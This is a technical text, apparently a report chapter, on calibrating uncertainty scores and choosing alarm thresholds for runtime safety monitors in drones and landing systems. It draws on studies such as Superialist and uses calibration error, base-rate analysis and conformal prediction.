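| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Observed frequency | Difference |
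|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0 points |
| 65% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated confidence, so perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The point for 95% lies below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the points for 65% and 55% lie above it, which indicates underconfidence.

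The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of decisions in each group. If group b has n_b of the N decisions, an observed frequency a_b and an average confidence c_b, then:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

For the table, this is (100 × 0.10 + 50 × 0 + 30 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.10) / 200, or about 0.07. The maximum calibration error is the largest difference, 0.10.

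The errors at the top of the table are serious, even though the ECE is only 0.07. A developer who lets the drone fly through any gap with 95% confidence expects five mistakes in 100 and gets 15. The 10-point difference at 55% matters much less, because the drone would probably avoid those gaps anyway. That difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 20 decisions at that level and 13 were right, two more than the 11 expected.

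Testers check the calibration of predicted positions in a similar way. For each prediction, they draw the region that should contain the true position with probability p, then count how often it does. If 90% regions contain the true position only 80% of the time, they are too small. Testers repeat this for many values of p and average the differences between p and the observed frequency to get an ECE for positions.

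Developers can often correct poor calibration after training by using held-out data to rescale the confidence scores. But calibration alone does not make a score useful. The drone above was correct in 159 of its 200 decisions. If it had reported 79.5% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could have separated its correct decisions from its wrong ones.

A threshold needs an uncertainty score that is higher for bad decisions than for good ones. A common measure of this ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Ranking and calibration are largely separate. When Klushyn and colleagues recalibrated a detector on photographs of people, a measure of how well its uncertainty ranked the predictions stayed at 0.948, while the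 best method cut the average coverage error from 0.025 to 0.002. Another method raised the coverage error to 0.060 even though it improved the match between predicted and actual variance, so reporting only one calibration measure can be misleading.

If the developer sets the threshold from scores on reference flights, good ranking matters more than good calibration. Calibration is essential when someone reads the score as a probability or other software uses it in a calculation.

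### Which flights the percentage describes

When a developer claims 95% confidence, a reviewer has to ask which set of possible measurements the figure applies to, because the claim has no clear meaning unless that set is defined. The set is called the probability space, and the claim means that 95% of the intervals from it would contain the true value. Cima and colleagues explain that the 95% doesn't apply to one particular measurement, whose interval either contains the true value or doesn't.

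Over 100 landings with 1,000 images each, a system has 95% coverage whether its intervals are wrong for 50 scattered images in every landing or wrong for every image in five landings and right in the rest. Software that combines successive images might smooth out the scattered errors, but it could do little to correct errors that last a whole landing.

The same authors warn that good averages can hide weak regions. In the drone example, suppose that 80 of the 100 decisions made with 95% confidence concerned gaps between brick walls and 20 concerned gaps beside glass. If 76 of the brick decisions were right, the drone was perfectly calibrated for brick. The other nine right decisions were then beside glass, where the drone was right only 45% of the time despite its 95% confidence. Calibration over all 200 decisions would not show this difference. Rescaling every confidence by the same rule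 would make the drone underconfident for brick and leave it dangerously overconfident for glass.

Errors that are correlated across successive images are a further problem for navigation software, which often combines measurements over time with a Kalman filter. The filter weights each measurement according to its expected error and assumes that the errors average zero, have known variances and are uncorrelated. Cima and colleagues note that an isolated error may disappear when a single pixel changes, but that errors persist across images when training data are scarce, which violates the assumption that they are uncorrelated.

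If each of n measurements has standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is:

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

Averaging the estimates from 25 images, each with an error of 2 metres, would leave an uncertainty of 0.4 metres if the errors were independent, 1.4 metres if their correlation were 0.5, and 2 metres if they were perfectly correlated. Software that assumes independence would report 0.4 metres in all three cases. Any score based on how much the network's outputs vary from image to image has the same problem, because a persistent error produces outputs that vary very little.

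### Tests on landing and runway detection

Most of the recent aviation tests of these scores use images of runways. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks to locate the four corners of a runway and predict a standard deviation for each coordinate. They used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images, all cropped around the runway. The most accurate network was off by half a pixel on average. They tested the uncertainty of a smaller network, which typically predicted a standard deviation of about one pixel and was slightly overconfident. They suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. All the networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop.

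To catch confident mistakes, the team added a check adapted from satellite navigation. The software calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, works out where the corners should appear from there, and compares these points with the network's predictions. Four corners give eight coordinates, but position and orientation require only six, so the software can use the two extra values to check whether the predictions are consistent. It divides the mismatch by the predicted uncertainty and raises an alarm if the result is too large.

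To test the check, the researchers took the network's predictions and moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres, copying a mistake the network had made. The check clearly separated the altered cases from the normal ones. But it gets weaker as the errors in the corners become more correlated. If all four corners shift together, they may fit some other aircraft position perfectly, and the check will miss the error.

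Calibration also affects this check's false alarm rate. Suppose the developer sets the alarm limit so that 1% of normal images would exceed it if the predicted standard deviations were correct. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than predicted, the mismatch score is 44% too high on average, and about 4% of normal images exceed the limit.

Valentin and colleagues (2026) broke a landing network's internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns followed the structure of the runway, while others followed incidental features such as haze or colour. A simple classifier that used 34 of the patterns, most of them related to the runway, detected images outside the network's scope with an AUROC of 0.96. That is high, but the dataset was artificial, so the result may not carry over to real failures in flight.

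Dario and colleagues designed a fairer way to compare different kinds of monitor. They trained a runway detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They also made 15 damaged copies of the test set by adding blur, fog, noise or excess brightness at three strengths. One monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside its permitted approach path, another checked image properties, and a third checked the detector's internal values. For each monitor, they measured the share of dangerous images caught, the share missed and the share of safe images rejected. The approach-path monitor could not detect the damage because damaging an image does not change the aircraft's recorded position.

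They also found that only 64% of the original training images met their own definition of the approach path, and removed the rest. Such problems often go unnoticed. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on runway datasets, landing studies typically use private data or images from a single simulator, and rarely describe their data's operational design domain in detail. Good results from such a study are weak evidence of how the score would behave with another camera or at another airport.

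The test of an uncertainty score also depends on how success is measured. One detector that Zouzou and colleagues tested scored 96.9 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, which counts a box as correct if it overlaps the runway well enough. But the next stage of a landing system needs the whole runway in the box to find the runway's corners. When Zouzou and colleagues added that requirement, the score fell to 0.8. Enlarging the boxes with conformal prediction, a statistical method, raised it to 56.9. Testing an uncertainty score against only the standard measure would have counted nearly all of the original boxes as successes.

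### How uncertainty gets lost before it reaches the planner

Perception software often discards information about its uncertainty when it applies a cut-off. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues kept only detections with a confidence above 0.695. A detection at 69% is therefore lost, and one at 70% looks the same as one at 99% unless the software also forwards the confidence. Maps for obstacle avoidance can lose information in the same way when the software marks each cell only as free or occupied.

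The losses assigned to a crash and a detour can change the drone's decision. If the loss from a crash is 100 times the loss from a detour, flying through a gap that is clear with probability p has an expected loss equal to 100(1 − p) detours. The drone should therefore fly through only if p is above 99%. In the earlier example, the gap had a 55% chance of being clear, so the drone should take the detour. To use this rule, the developer also needs calibration data near 99%, where errors are so rare that measuring them takes many test decisions.

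Each stage uses different units, so the uncertainty must be converted before the next stage can use it. A camera network expresses uncertainty in pixels, but the planner needs metres, and the conversion depends on the distance and viewing angle. For a runway several kilometres away, an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated aircraft position off by hundreds of metres, according to Valentin and colleagues' 2026 paper.

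Klushyn and colleagues carried out this conversion for landing. They gave uncertain corners less weight when calculating the aircraft's position, then converted the uncertainty in the image into uncertainty in three dimensions for use by a Kalman filter. The uncertainty was well calibrated in the image but less so in three dimensions. They say the likely reasons are that the conversion approximates the geometry as linear near the estimated position, which is inaccurate when the runway is far away and small, and that it treats the camera's mounting and lens measurements as exact. Good calibration in the perception software therefore does not guarantee good calibration in later calculations.

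*Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (Prince, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) tested the final position estimate directly. In a flight simulator, a Cessna 172 taxied at Ohio University Airport without satellite navigation. A network identified the pavement, centrelines and stop lines in each camera image, and a Kalman-type filter compared them with a map to estimate the aircraft's position and uncertainty. The researchers tuned the system on 60 runs and tested it on 60 others.

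The ECE of the position estimate was 0.094. The filter assumed that errors follow a bell curve, but large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts. Fitting a distribution with heavier tails cut the ECE to 0.045 and the maximum calibration error from 0.164 to 0.093. However, the fitted distribution's tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, and other software that expects a finite variance could not use it directly.

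The median position error was 2 metres, but in the worst 5% of runs the error was about 37 metres or more. Nine of the 60 runs never settled on a good position, mostly on long straight stretches with no markings in view, where images from different places look alike. In one failure the paper illustrates, the filter assigned high confidence to a wrong position. The filter used the same noise level for every image, so it could not give a poor image less weight, which may have contributed. The calibration figures combine 100 moments from each run, or 6,000 in total, but errors persist from moment to moment, so these provide much less evidence than 6,000 independent moments would.

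Both projects carry uncertainty from the camera through to a position estimate, but neither tests whether a planner makes better choices when it receives that uncertainty, which is what matters most for decision uncertainty. Until a developer has shown that the planner does so on a particular aircraft, a threshold on perception uncertainty limits only one possible cause of bad decisions.

### What a reviewer should ask for

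Before discussing any value for the threshold, a reviewer should ask the developer for:

- A precise definition of the score, including its formula, its inputs and the length of any time window.
- A description of the flights to which each percentage applies, with the number of separate flights as well as the number of images.
- Proof that the test data is separate from the data used for training and recalibration. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway in the same set, because a random split would have put near-identical images in both.
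- A reliability diagram with the number of cases in each group, if anyone will treat the score as a probability. It should cover each important condition separately, such as low sun, rain or glass buildings.
- The AUROC or a similar measure of ranking, tested against failures that matter to the aircraft. For a delivery drone, a near-collision is a better test than a slightly misplaced box.
- A list of every known failure during which the score stayed low, with the likely cause. If these failures have a common cause, the aircraft may need a second score or a separate sensor.
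- Results on inputs that the developer deliberately made unfamiliar, including some that are hard to notice.
- The delay between the camera image and the score, measured on the aircraft's own computer with all other software running.
- A trace of the score through the software, showing where it changes units, where the software discards it and which decisions it can affect.
- A rule for repeating these tests after a change to the camera, the network or the planner, since any of them can change what a given score means.

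## Setting the threshold from recorded flights

After a score has passed these tests, the developer still has to choose a threshold, usually a value that normal reference flights seldom reach. Khatiri and colleagues did this for a monitor they named Superialist, and they describe each step in enough detail to follow. Their score measures visible inconsistency, so in this section "decision uncertainty" means visible inconsistency unless otherwise noted.

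### Generating and labelling the flights

The flights came from Surrealist, a program that searches for obstacle layouts that are hard for a drone. It starts with a short mission past two boxes, keeps one box fixed, and repeatedly moves, resizes and rotates the other. The search favours layouts in which the drone passes close to both boxes and takes different paths on repeated runs. This variation suggests that the planner rates two routes almost equally.

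Six searches, with nine runs of each layout, produced about 5,000 simulated flights. The researchers kept the 956 flights from the most varied search, which had 107 layouts. They used 767 for training and the other 189, from 21 layouts, as a first test set. A second test set, of 542 flights from an older version of the program that looked only for close passes, showed whether the monitor also worked on flights from a different kind of search.

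Three of the authors then independently labelled all 731 test flights from plots of the flight paths. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or if it came within 3 metres on a path with a high risk of collision. They called it uncertain if part of the path was erratic or indecisive. Each flight received the label most of them chose. The three disagreed on 10.5% of flights in the first set and 6.5% in the second, mostly borderline cases.

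The study measures the threshold against these labels, which involve judgement. An earlier study counted any flight within 1.5 metres of an obstacle as unsafe, and the new labels differed from that rule on 9% of flights in the first set and 12% in the second. The labellers also judged safety and hesitation from the same plot. Seeing a path end at a box could have made an earlier wobble look more like hesitation, which would exaggerate the link between hesitation and unsafe flights.

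### Turning headings into a score

Superialist uses only the headings that the obstacle-avoidance module commands, because the drone has to turn its single camera to look for a path. The researchers also tried adding the commanded positions, but the network then learned the training flights too closely. The calculation has five steps:

1. Remove false jumps in the heading. A 10° turn from 175° gives −175° in PX4's numbering, which looks like a turn of 350°.
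2. Cut the headings into 5-second windows of 25 values each, with a new window every 2.5 seconds.
3. Subtract the window's average heading from each value, so that a wobble looks the same whether the drone is flying north or east.
4. Compress and reconstruct the window with an autoencoder, and calculate the average squared error.
5. Average this error over four consecutive windows.

If h_i is a heading after step 3 and ĥ_i is its reconstruction, the error for window t is:

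L_t = (1/25) Σ_i (h_i − ĥ_i)²

The uncertainty score is then:

S_t = (L_t + L_(t−1) + L_(t−2) + L_(t−3)) / 4

The researchers trained the autoencoder only on normal flight, so it reconstructs ordinary headings well but unusual ones badly. To find normal flight without labelling it, they kept the windows in which the drone stayed more than 3 metres from every obstacle for the next 50 seconds. That left 17,191 of the 37,810 training windows.

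They averaged over four windows because an ordinary turn at a waypoint briefly raises the error. Suppose a turn raises the error to 0.5 in two overlapping windows and leaves it at 0.04 in the other two. The score is 0.27, which is too low to trigger a false alarm. Averaging also delays correct alarms. If the drone hesitates and the error stays at 0.4, the score doesn't trigger an alarm until it reaches 0.31 with the third such window, about 10 seconds after the hesitation began.

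### Reading the threshold from a histogram

The researchers plotted a histogram of the errors on the 17,191 normal windows. Most were below 0.05, the count dropped sharply above 0.2, and the largest error was 0.4. They set the threshold at 0.3. If the headings were in radians, as in PX4's own logs, a score of 0.3 means the reconstruction was typically off by about 31°.

The researchers chose a value below the maximum because some hesitant flights had probably passed the distance filter, and because they preferred a few extra false alarms to missed hesitation. The threshold of 0.3 flagged 39 of the normal windows, from four flights. The researchers reviewed those flights and judged all four to be hesitant, so they counted no false alarms in the training data.

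The histogram supports a range of thresholds rather than 0.3 in particular. A value of 0.2, where the count drops, would have better suited the stated preference for catching hesitation, and 0.25 or 0.35 would have been as easy to defend as 0.3. The paper reports results only for 0.3, so a reader cannot see how another threshold would have changed them. According to the paper, its public replication package contains all the data and code, so another team could run the comparison. However, the researchers chose the threshold from training data and did not adjust it to the test flights, so the test results fairly measure how 0.3 performs in this simulator.

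A developer using this method should count alarms per flight as well as per window. The 39 windows are only 0.2% of the normal data, but a training flight contained about 49 windows. If alarms occurred independently at that rate, roughly one flight in ten would have had at least one. They actually occurred in only four flights, because a drone that hesitates tends to keep hesitating and each score shares three of its four windows with the next.

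### Results on the test flights

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of the cases of interest that the monitor catches. Superialist recognised hesitation well:

| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant flights with an alarm | 27 | 155 |
| Hesitant flights without an alarm | 5 | 11 |
| Steady flights with an alarm | 3 | 7 |
| Steady flights without an alarm | 154 | 369 |
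| Precision | 90% | 96% |
| Recall | 84% | 93% |

The same alarms predicted danger much less well:

| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 | 120 |
| Unsafe flights without an alarm | 12 | 18 |
| Safe flights with an alarm | 17 | 42 |
| Safe flights without an alarm | 147 | 362 |
| Precision | 43% | 74% |
| Recall | 52% | 87% |

Most of the drop comes from the weak link between hesitation and danger. In the second set, described earlier, 11% of the unsafe flights showed no hesitation and 26% of the hesitant flights stayed safe. In the first set, 36% of the unsafe flights showed no hesitation and 50% of the hesitant flights stayed safe, so even a monitor that matched every hesitation label would have had a recall of only 64% for unsafe flights.

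In the second set, Superialist caught 120 unsafe flights and only 123 showed hesitation, so a better autoencoder could have caught very few more. Superialist still missed 13% of the unsafe flights in that set and 48% in the first, far more than the 0.8% allowed in the earlier worked example.

The difference between the two sets is a reason for caution, because both came from the same simulator, drone and type of obstacle. The first set had only 25 unsafe flights, and Khatiri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 80% for the share that showed hesitation. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the flights as independent when they were repeated runs of 21 layouts.

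Khatiri and colleagues suggest combining their score with signals from inside the planner. That may help, but those signals can miss the same flights the score misses. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller that brakes or holds position when several predictors disagree. Its developers traced 27 crashes from runs without a separate safety shield and found that this fallback was not active in the last second before any of them. The predictors share one image encoder, so its mistakes affect all of them.

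### How much warning the alarm gives

On average, the first alarm came 50 seconds before the drone got within 1 metre of an obstacle in the first test set, and 42 seconds before in the second. That is a long time for a pilot or a recovery function to act, but the drone was already close to the obstacles at the first alarm, on average about 3.5 metres away in the first set and 3.7 metres in the second.

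The warnings came long before the drone entered the unsafe area because it spent a lot of time hovering and turning near the boxes. In one flight, the alarms started about 90 seconds after take-off, the drone searched a small space for a way forward, and it entered the unsafe area at around 300 seconds. A faster drone would have less warning. With the half-second delay and the braking from the earlier wall example, a drone 3.5 metres from a box can stop 1 metre short of it only if it is flying at about 2.9 metres per second or less.

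An average warning time also doesn't show the shortest warnings, which determine whether the recovery function works on every flight. The paper gives no distribution of warning times, although it reports that signs of hesitation appeared at least a few seconds before danger in every case examined. A few seconds may be enough for an automatic stop but not for a remote pilot who is watching other aircraft. The researchers also did not test whether acting on an alarm would have prevented the crash.

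### Why most alarms would be false in service

The 96% precision measured on the second test set would not carry over to ordinary flights, because 31% of the flights in that set were hesitant. False alarms would make up a larger share of alarms in service than in testing, as in the earlier example with invented figures.

Let π be the share of flights that are hesitant, R the recall and F the share of steady flights that raise an alarm. The share of alarms that are right is:

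πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

In the second test set, R was 155/166, or 93.4%, and F was 7/376, or 1.9%. If those rates carry over, 100,000 flights would give:

| Hesitant flights | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31%, as in the test set | 28,598 | 1,292 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 934 | 1,843 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 1,860 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,861 | 0.5% |

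If one flight in 1,000 were hesitant, a pilot watching 20 flights at a time would see a false alarm in about one round out of 3 and a correct alarm in about one round out of 54. Even a correct alarm means only that the drone is hesitating. If 74% of hesitant flights became unsafe, as in the second set, about one alarm in 28 would come before a flight became unsafe.

The 5% is rough because it depends on only seven false alarms. A 95% confidence interval for F runs from about 0.9% to 3.8%, so the share of correct alarms could be between 2% and 9%. F might also be lower in open air than among boxes, where even a steady drone has to turn more often. Wind could raise F.

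F would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one false alarm per 1,070 steady flights, for half the alarms to be right at this base rate. Raising the threshold might achieve that, but the system would miss more hesitation. A developer would also need about 3,200 steady flights without a false alarm to be 95% confident that F was that low, and the second test set had only 376. With a precision of 5%, an alarm could justify slowing down but not an unplanned landing.

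### Which flights count as normal

A threshold set from normal flights depends on the rule for deciding what is normal. If the rule includes too many troubled flights, high scores count as normal and the threshold ends up too high. If it excludes too much, the threshold ends up too low and harmless manoeuvres set off alarms. The distance filter of Khatiri and colleagues removed more than half of the training windows, including any in which the drone handled a close obstacle well. The autoencoder was therefore trained on few such manoeuvres and may reconstruct them badly.

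Other researchers have faced the same problem with detectors of mechanical, sensor and navigation faults. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) collected 1,396 real flights by PX4 drones, mostly indoors and totalling more than 52 hours. Experts examined the logs for errors in the drone's estimate of its position and motion, and found nothing wrong in 900 flights. The other 36% of flights had some anomaly or suspicious behaviour, but the marked anomalies take up only 4.8% of the flight time.

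If a developer ignored the labels, treated all that flight time as normal and set a threshold at the 99th percentile of some score, only 1% of the time could exceed the threshold. The monitor would then catch at most about a fifth of the anomalous time, however good the score was. If the developer instead discarded every flight with an anomaly, they would also lose many minutes of ordinary flying. Even in the flights with faulty position data from cameras or similar sensors, the anomalies filled only a quarter of the time.

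Reviewing thousands of flights takes experts a long time, but a program can do some of the sorting. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Self-flying Delivery Drones* (Sidahmed and Jones, 2020) describes an algorithm that learned normal behaviour from 5,000 real delivery flights without labelled anomalies. It fits a model of flight and discards the missions that don't match. The method works even when the data includes many bad flights, but it cannot detect a dangerous behaviour that most of the fleet shares. If every drone in a fleet hesitated at glass buildings, a similar method might classify the hesitation as normal.

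Whether a flight counts as normal sometimes depends on where the aircraft will fly. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (Tan, Minn and colleagues, 2025) describes RADD, a detector that combines learned models with rules whose limits come from the smallest and largest values in normal simulated flights. The researchers tested it in a wind that made the drone unstable but still let it finish its mission. They counted every moment of that flight as anomalous, and RADD flagged 97% of them. An operator on a windy coast might consider the same flight normal, in which case 97% would be the false-alarm rate.

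Tan and colleagues set one limit by experiment instead. With advice from people in the drone industry, they measured how long real DJI drones took to respond to a command. The worst delay under normal conditions was about 2 seconds, so they treat any longer delay as an anomaly. This limit is easy to explain to an operator or a regulator because, unlike a reconstruction error of 0.3, it has a physical meaning.

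### Taking a threshold to another mission or aircraft

A threshold can fail even when the aircraft stays the same. Tan and colleagues compared RADD with DronLomaly, an earlier detector that predicts the drone's next state and raises an alarm if the prediction is too far off. On normal missions with randomly chosen routes, DronLomaly flagged 38% of the data with its threshold set at 2 standard deviations and 13% at 3. If the errors had followed a bell curve with the expected spread, it would have flagged about 5% and 0.3%.

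Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 standard deviations cut the share of data the detector flagged in a simulated crash from 95% to 5%, and it still gave frequent false alarms. RADD flagged 99% of the crash data and 2.3% of the normal data. Most of its false alarms were isolated readings, which a developer could suppress by requiring several flagged readings in a row before raising an alarm.

The threshold of 0.3 for Superialist is just as specific to the setup that produced it. The score is the error of one trained network, so retraining the network could change the size of a normal error. The score also depends on the drone turning to look around. A drone with cameras on all sides could switch between two routes without changing its heading, and the score would stay low. All the simulated missions had three waypoints, two static boxes and no wind. A gust that forces repeated corrections,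 or a bird that makes the planner change course for good reason, might produce the same heading pattern as hesitation.

Khatiri and colleagues published the study in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2025 and presented it at a software engineering conference in April 2026 with the same main figures. They list wind, moving obstacles and real flights as future work. No follow-up testing Superialist on a real aircraft appears to have been published by December 2026.

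Real-flight tests of other drone detectors give some reason for caution. Khushivant (2026), in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, tried to detect chipped propeller blades from the vibration of a six-rotor drone, using 18 real flights. Khushivant trained each detector on 17 flights and scored it on the remaining one. When an autoencoder was set to catch 80% of the faulty data, it also raised false alarms on 42% of the healthy data. When it was set to catch 90%, the false-alarm rate rose to 75%. Khushivant's own method, which compares a statistical model of healthy flight with models of each damaged rotor, caught 80% of the faulty data with a false-alarm rate of 20%.

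These rates don't apply to hesitation, because a small chip is a subtle fault and 17 flights provide little training data. But they come from real flights, and they are far above the 1.9% of steady flights that Superialist flagged in simulation.

Khushivant also reports a threshold at the 95th percentile of the healthy scores, which by definition flags 5% of the healthy data. At that setting, the method reportedly detects 81% of the lightly damaged data and 93% of the heavily damaged data. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 20% false-alarm rate at 80% detection, and the 20% rate is safer for planning. Even at 5%, with a new window every two-thirds of a second, a healthy drone would cross the threshold about once every 13 seconds on average.

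A detector that adds up evidence over time can do worse. Khushivant tested one that accumulates small deviations from normal flight and never resets. It flagged all 12 damaged flights, after about 21 seconds on average, but eventually flagged all six healthy ones too. A developer should therefore test a threshold on flights at least as long as those planned for service.

Some studies do not choose a threshold. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Fixed-Wing UAV Agricultural Mapping Missions Using Deep Learning* tested three autoencoders on 13 real flights in which the researchers had deliberately shifted the aircraft's centre of gravity, and reported the AUROC, which needs no threshold. The AUROC is a sensible way to compare networks, but someone who wanted to fly with one of them would still have to choose a threshold and measure how often it gave false alarms.

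## Setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee

Khatiri and colleagues used their judgement to choose a threshold of 0.3 from a histogram. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, instead calculates the threshold from the false-alarm rate the developer chooses to accept. It works for scores of both internal doubt and visible inconsistency because it uses only the order of the scores.

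### From ranked flights to a threshold

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The developer splits the data, using some flights to train the score and keeping others as reference flights. For an acceptable false-alarm rate α, the steps are:

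1. Collect n reference flights, all of them safe.
2. Find the highest score in each flight.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Use the kth smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever the score goes above it.

With 999 reference flights and an α of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. Nine of the reference flights scored above it.

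This works because a new safe flight from the same source, which brings the total to 1,000, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It raises a false alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. The flights only need to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 flights is equally likely. Their scores don't have to follow a bell curve.

The guarantee on false alarms holds even if the score is useless. If the score were random noise, 1% of safe flights would still raise an alarm, but the alarm would catch only 1% of dangerous flights. The developer therefore still needs the ranking tests described earlier.

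### What the 1% means

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 reference flights the developer might have collected. Any one set may contain unusually calm or troubled flights. Angelopoulos and Bates give the formula for this variation. With 999 flights, the true false-alarm rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1% should use the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th.

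The 1% is also an average over conditions, like the miss rate discussed earlier, so the rate in some conditions can be much higher.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCORE*, measured this effect for drones that fly through caves and collapsed buildings. They ranked errors in the estimated distance to obstacles and used the result as a safety margin, which should have been large enough 90% of the time. They tested it on recordings that other researchers had made in real bad weather for work on driving. They then tried a margin that grows as visibility falls, which they estimated from the number of laser pulses that return to the sensor. The margin was large enough in these shares of cases:

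| Weather | One margin for all weather | Margin based on visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Snow | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| Rain | 89.6% | 83.1% |
| Light fog | 78.0% | 82.5% |
| Dense fog | 76.2% | 92.6% |

The visibility-based margin fixed the problem in dense fog, where it averaged 3.2 metres instead of 2.4. But it did worse in rain and was still too small in light fog, so a developer should check the rate in each condition even after such a correction.

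Another remedy is to apply the ranking rule separately to each condition, which guarantees the average rate within each one. This takes more data, since an α of 1% requires at least 99 reference flights for each condition, such as dusk or rain. The drone must also recognise the condition in flight.

### Why the flight is usually the unit

Many scores produce a new value every few seconds, but the ranking should use only one value per flight. A drone that hesitates in one 5-second window will probably hesitate in the next, so the windows of a new flight are not exchangeable with those of other flights. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) ranks whole runs for this reason. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), a study of robot arms, proves that ranking the highest score in each run limits the share of successful runs with any false alarm.

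Ranking windows also limits the false-alarm rate per window, when the rate that matters is per flight. With 49 independent windows per flight, a 1% false-alarm rate per window means at least one false alarm on 39% of flights. Ranking windows also overstates the amount of evidence, because 1,000 windows from 20 flights may provide little more information than 20 independent observations.

Sometimes even whole flights should not count as separate observations. If each obstacle layout counts as one observation, the PX4 flights provide only 107, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 108. Fifty deliveries on the same windy afternoon may be closer to one observation than to 50.

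Flight length matters too. A threshold set using ten-minute flights could give nearly three times the expected false-alarm rate on half-hour flights, because the score has three times as long to cross it.

If a drone has two scores, the developer can require both to cross their thresholds before an alarm. The guarantee still holds, because each score alone would also have triggered every such alarm. In the robot-arm study, this combination caught 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either score crossed its threshold caught all of them, but with many more false alarms.

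### A guarantee for missed detections

To estimate how many dangerous flights would score below the threshold, the developer needs a reference set of dangerous flights, not just safe ones. Each flight's score should be the highest value it reaches before it becomes too late to recover. The developer can then apply the ranking rule starting from the lowest score. With N dangerous flights and an acceptable miss rate ε, the threshold is the score with rank ⌊(N + 1)ε⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

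The lowest miss rate this method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1). In the earlier example, the monitor could miss at most 0.8% of dangerous situations, so the developer would need at least 124 dangerous flights. With exactly 124, the threshold would be the lowest score among them.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used this approach for driver warnings and robotic grasping. They suggest collecting about 1.5 times the minimum number of examples, or about 30 for a miss rate of 5%. They also show that a warning system that relies only on the ranking of scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (N + 1)ε, where N is the number of dangerous examples and ε is the target miss rate. With 50 dangerous examples, which is too few for a target miss rate of 0.8%, at least 59% of safe flights would raise an alarm.

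Even with enough examples, meeting the guarantee with a poor score causes many false alarms. The second PX4 test set had 138 unsafe flights, more than the minimum of 124, but some of them were as smooth as safe ones. A threshold low enough to catch those flights would probably raise an alarm on most safe flights too.

The dangerous flights must also have the same mix of dangers as flights in service, which is hard to arrange. The PX4 flights came from a program that searches for difficult obstacle layouts, and a delivery drone will meet a different mix. A miss rate of 0.8% on the PX4 flights would therefore not guarantee the same rate for deliveries over a town.

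Luo and colleagues point out that misses may also come in clusters. This matters little to a driver who has at most one serious near-collision in a lifetime, but more to a company with a large fleet. If low sun causes one drone's monitor to miss an obstacle, it may cause 30 other monitors to miss obstacles that evening. Luo and colleagues found little clustering in two driving datasets, but misses could cluster more in a fleet of identical drones flying in the same weather.

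### How much evidence a low rate needs

The lowest false-alarm rate that n reference flights can support is 1/(n + 1). A rate of 5% requires at least 19 flights, 1% requires 99, and 1 in 100,000 requires 99,999. With fewer flights, k is larger than n, so no score has rank k. The threshold is then infinite, and the monitor meets the limit on false alarms but never raises an alarm, even when it should.

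With the minimum number of calibration flights, the threshold depends entirely on the flight with the highest score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs per task and a target false-alarm rate (α) of 5%, so the threshold for each task was the highest of 19 scores. A threshold set this way has a one-in-20 chance of raising false alarms on more than 14.6% of successful runs.

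Showing that an accident rate is low takes far more evidence. If failures occur at a constant rate of p per hour, the probability of flying T hours without one is e^(−pT), which drops to 5% when pT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T (the rule of three). Showing that failures occur less than once per million hours takes about three million failure-free hours, or more than ten years for a hundred drones flying eight hours a day. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

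The calculation also assumes that the software and conditions stay the same for the whole period. Few developers leave software unchanged for ten years, and hours flown with an old version count only to the extent that the new version behaves the same way.

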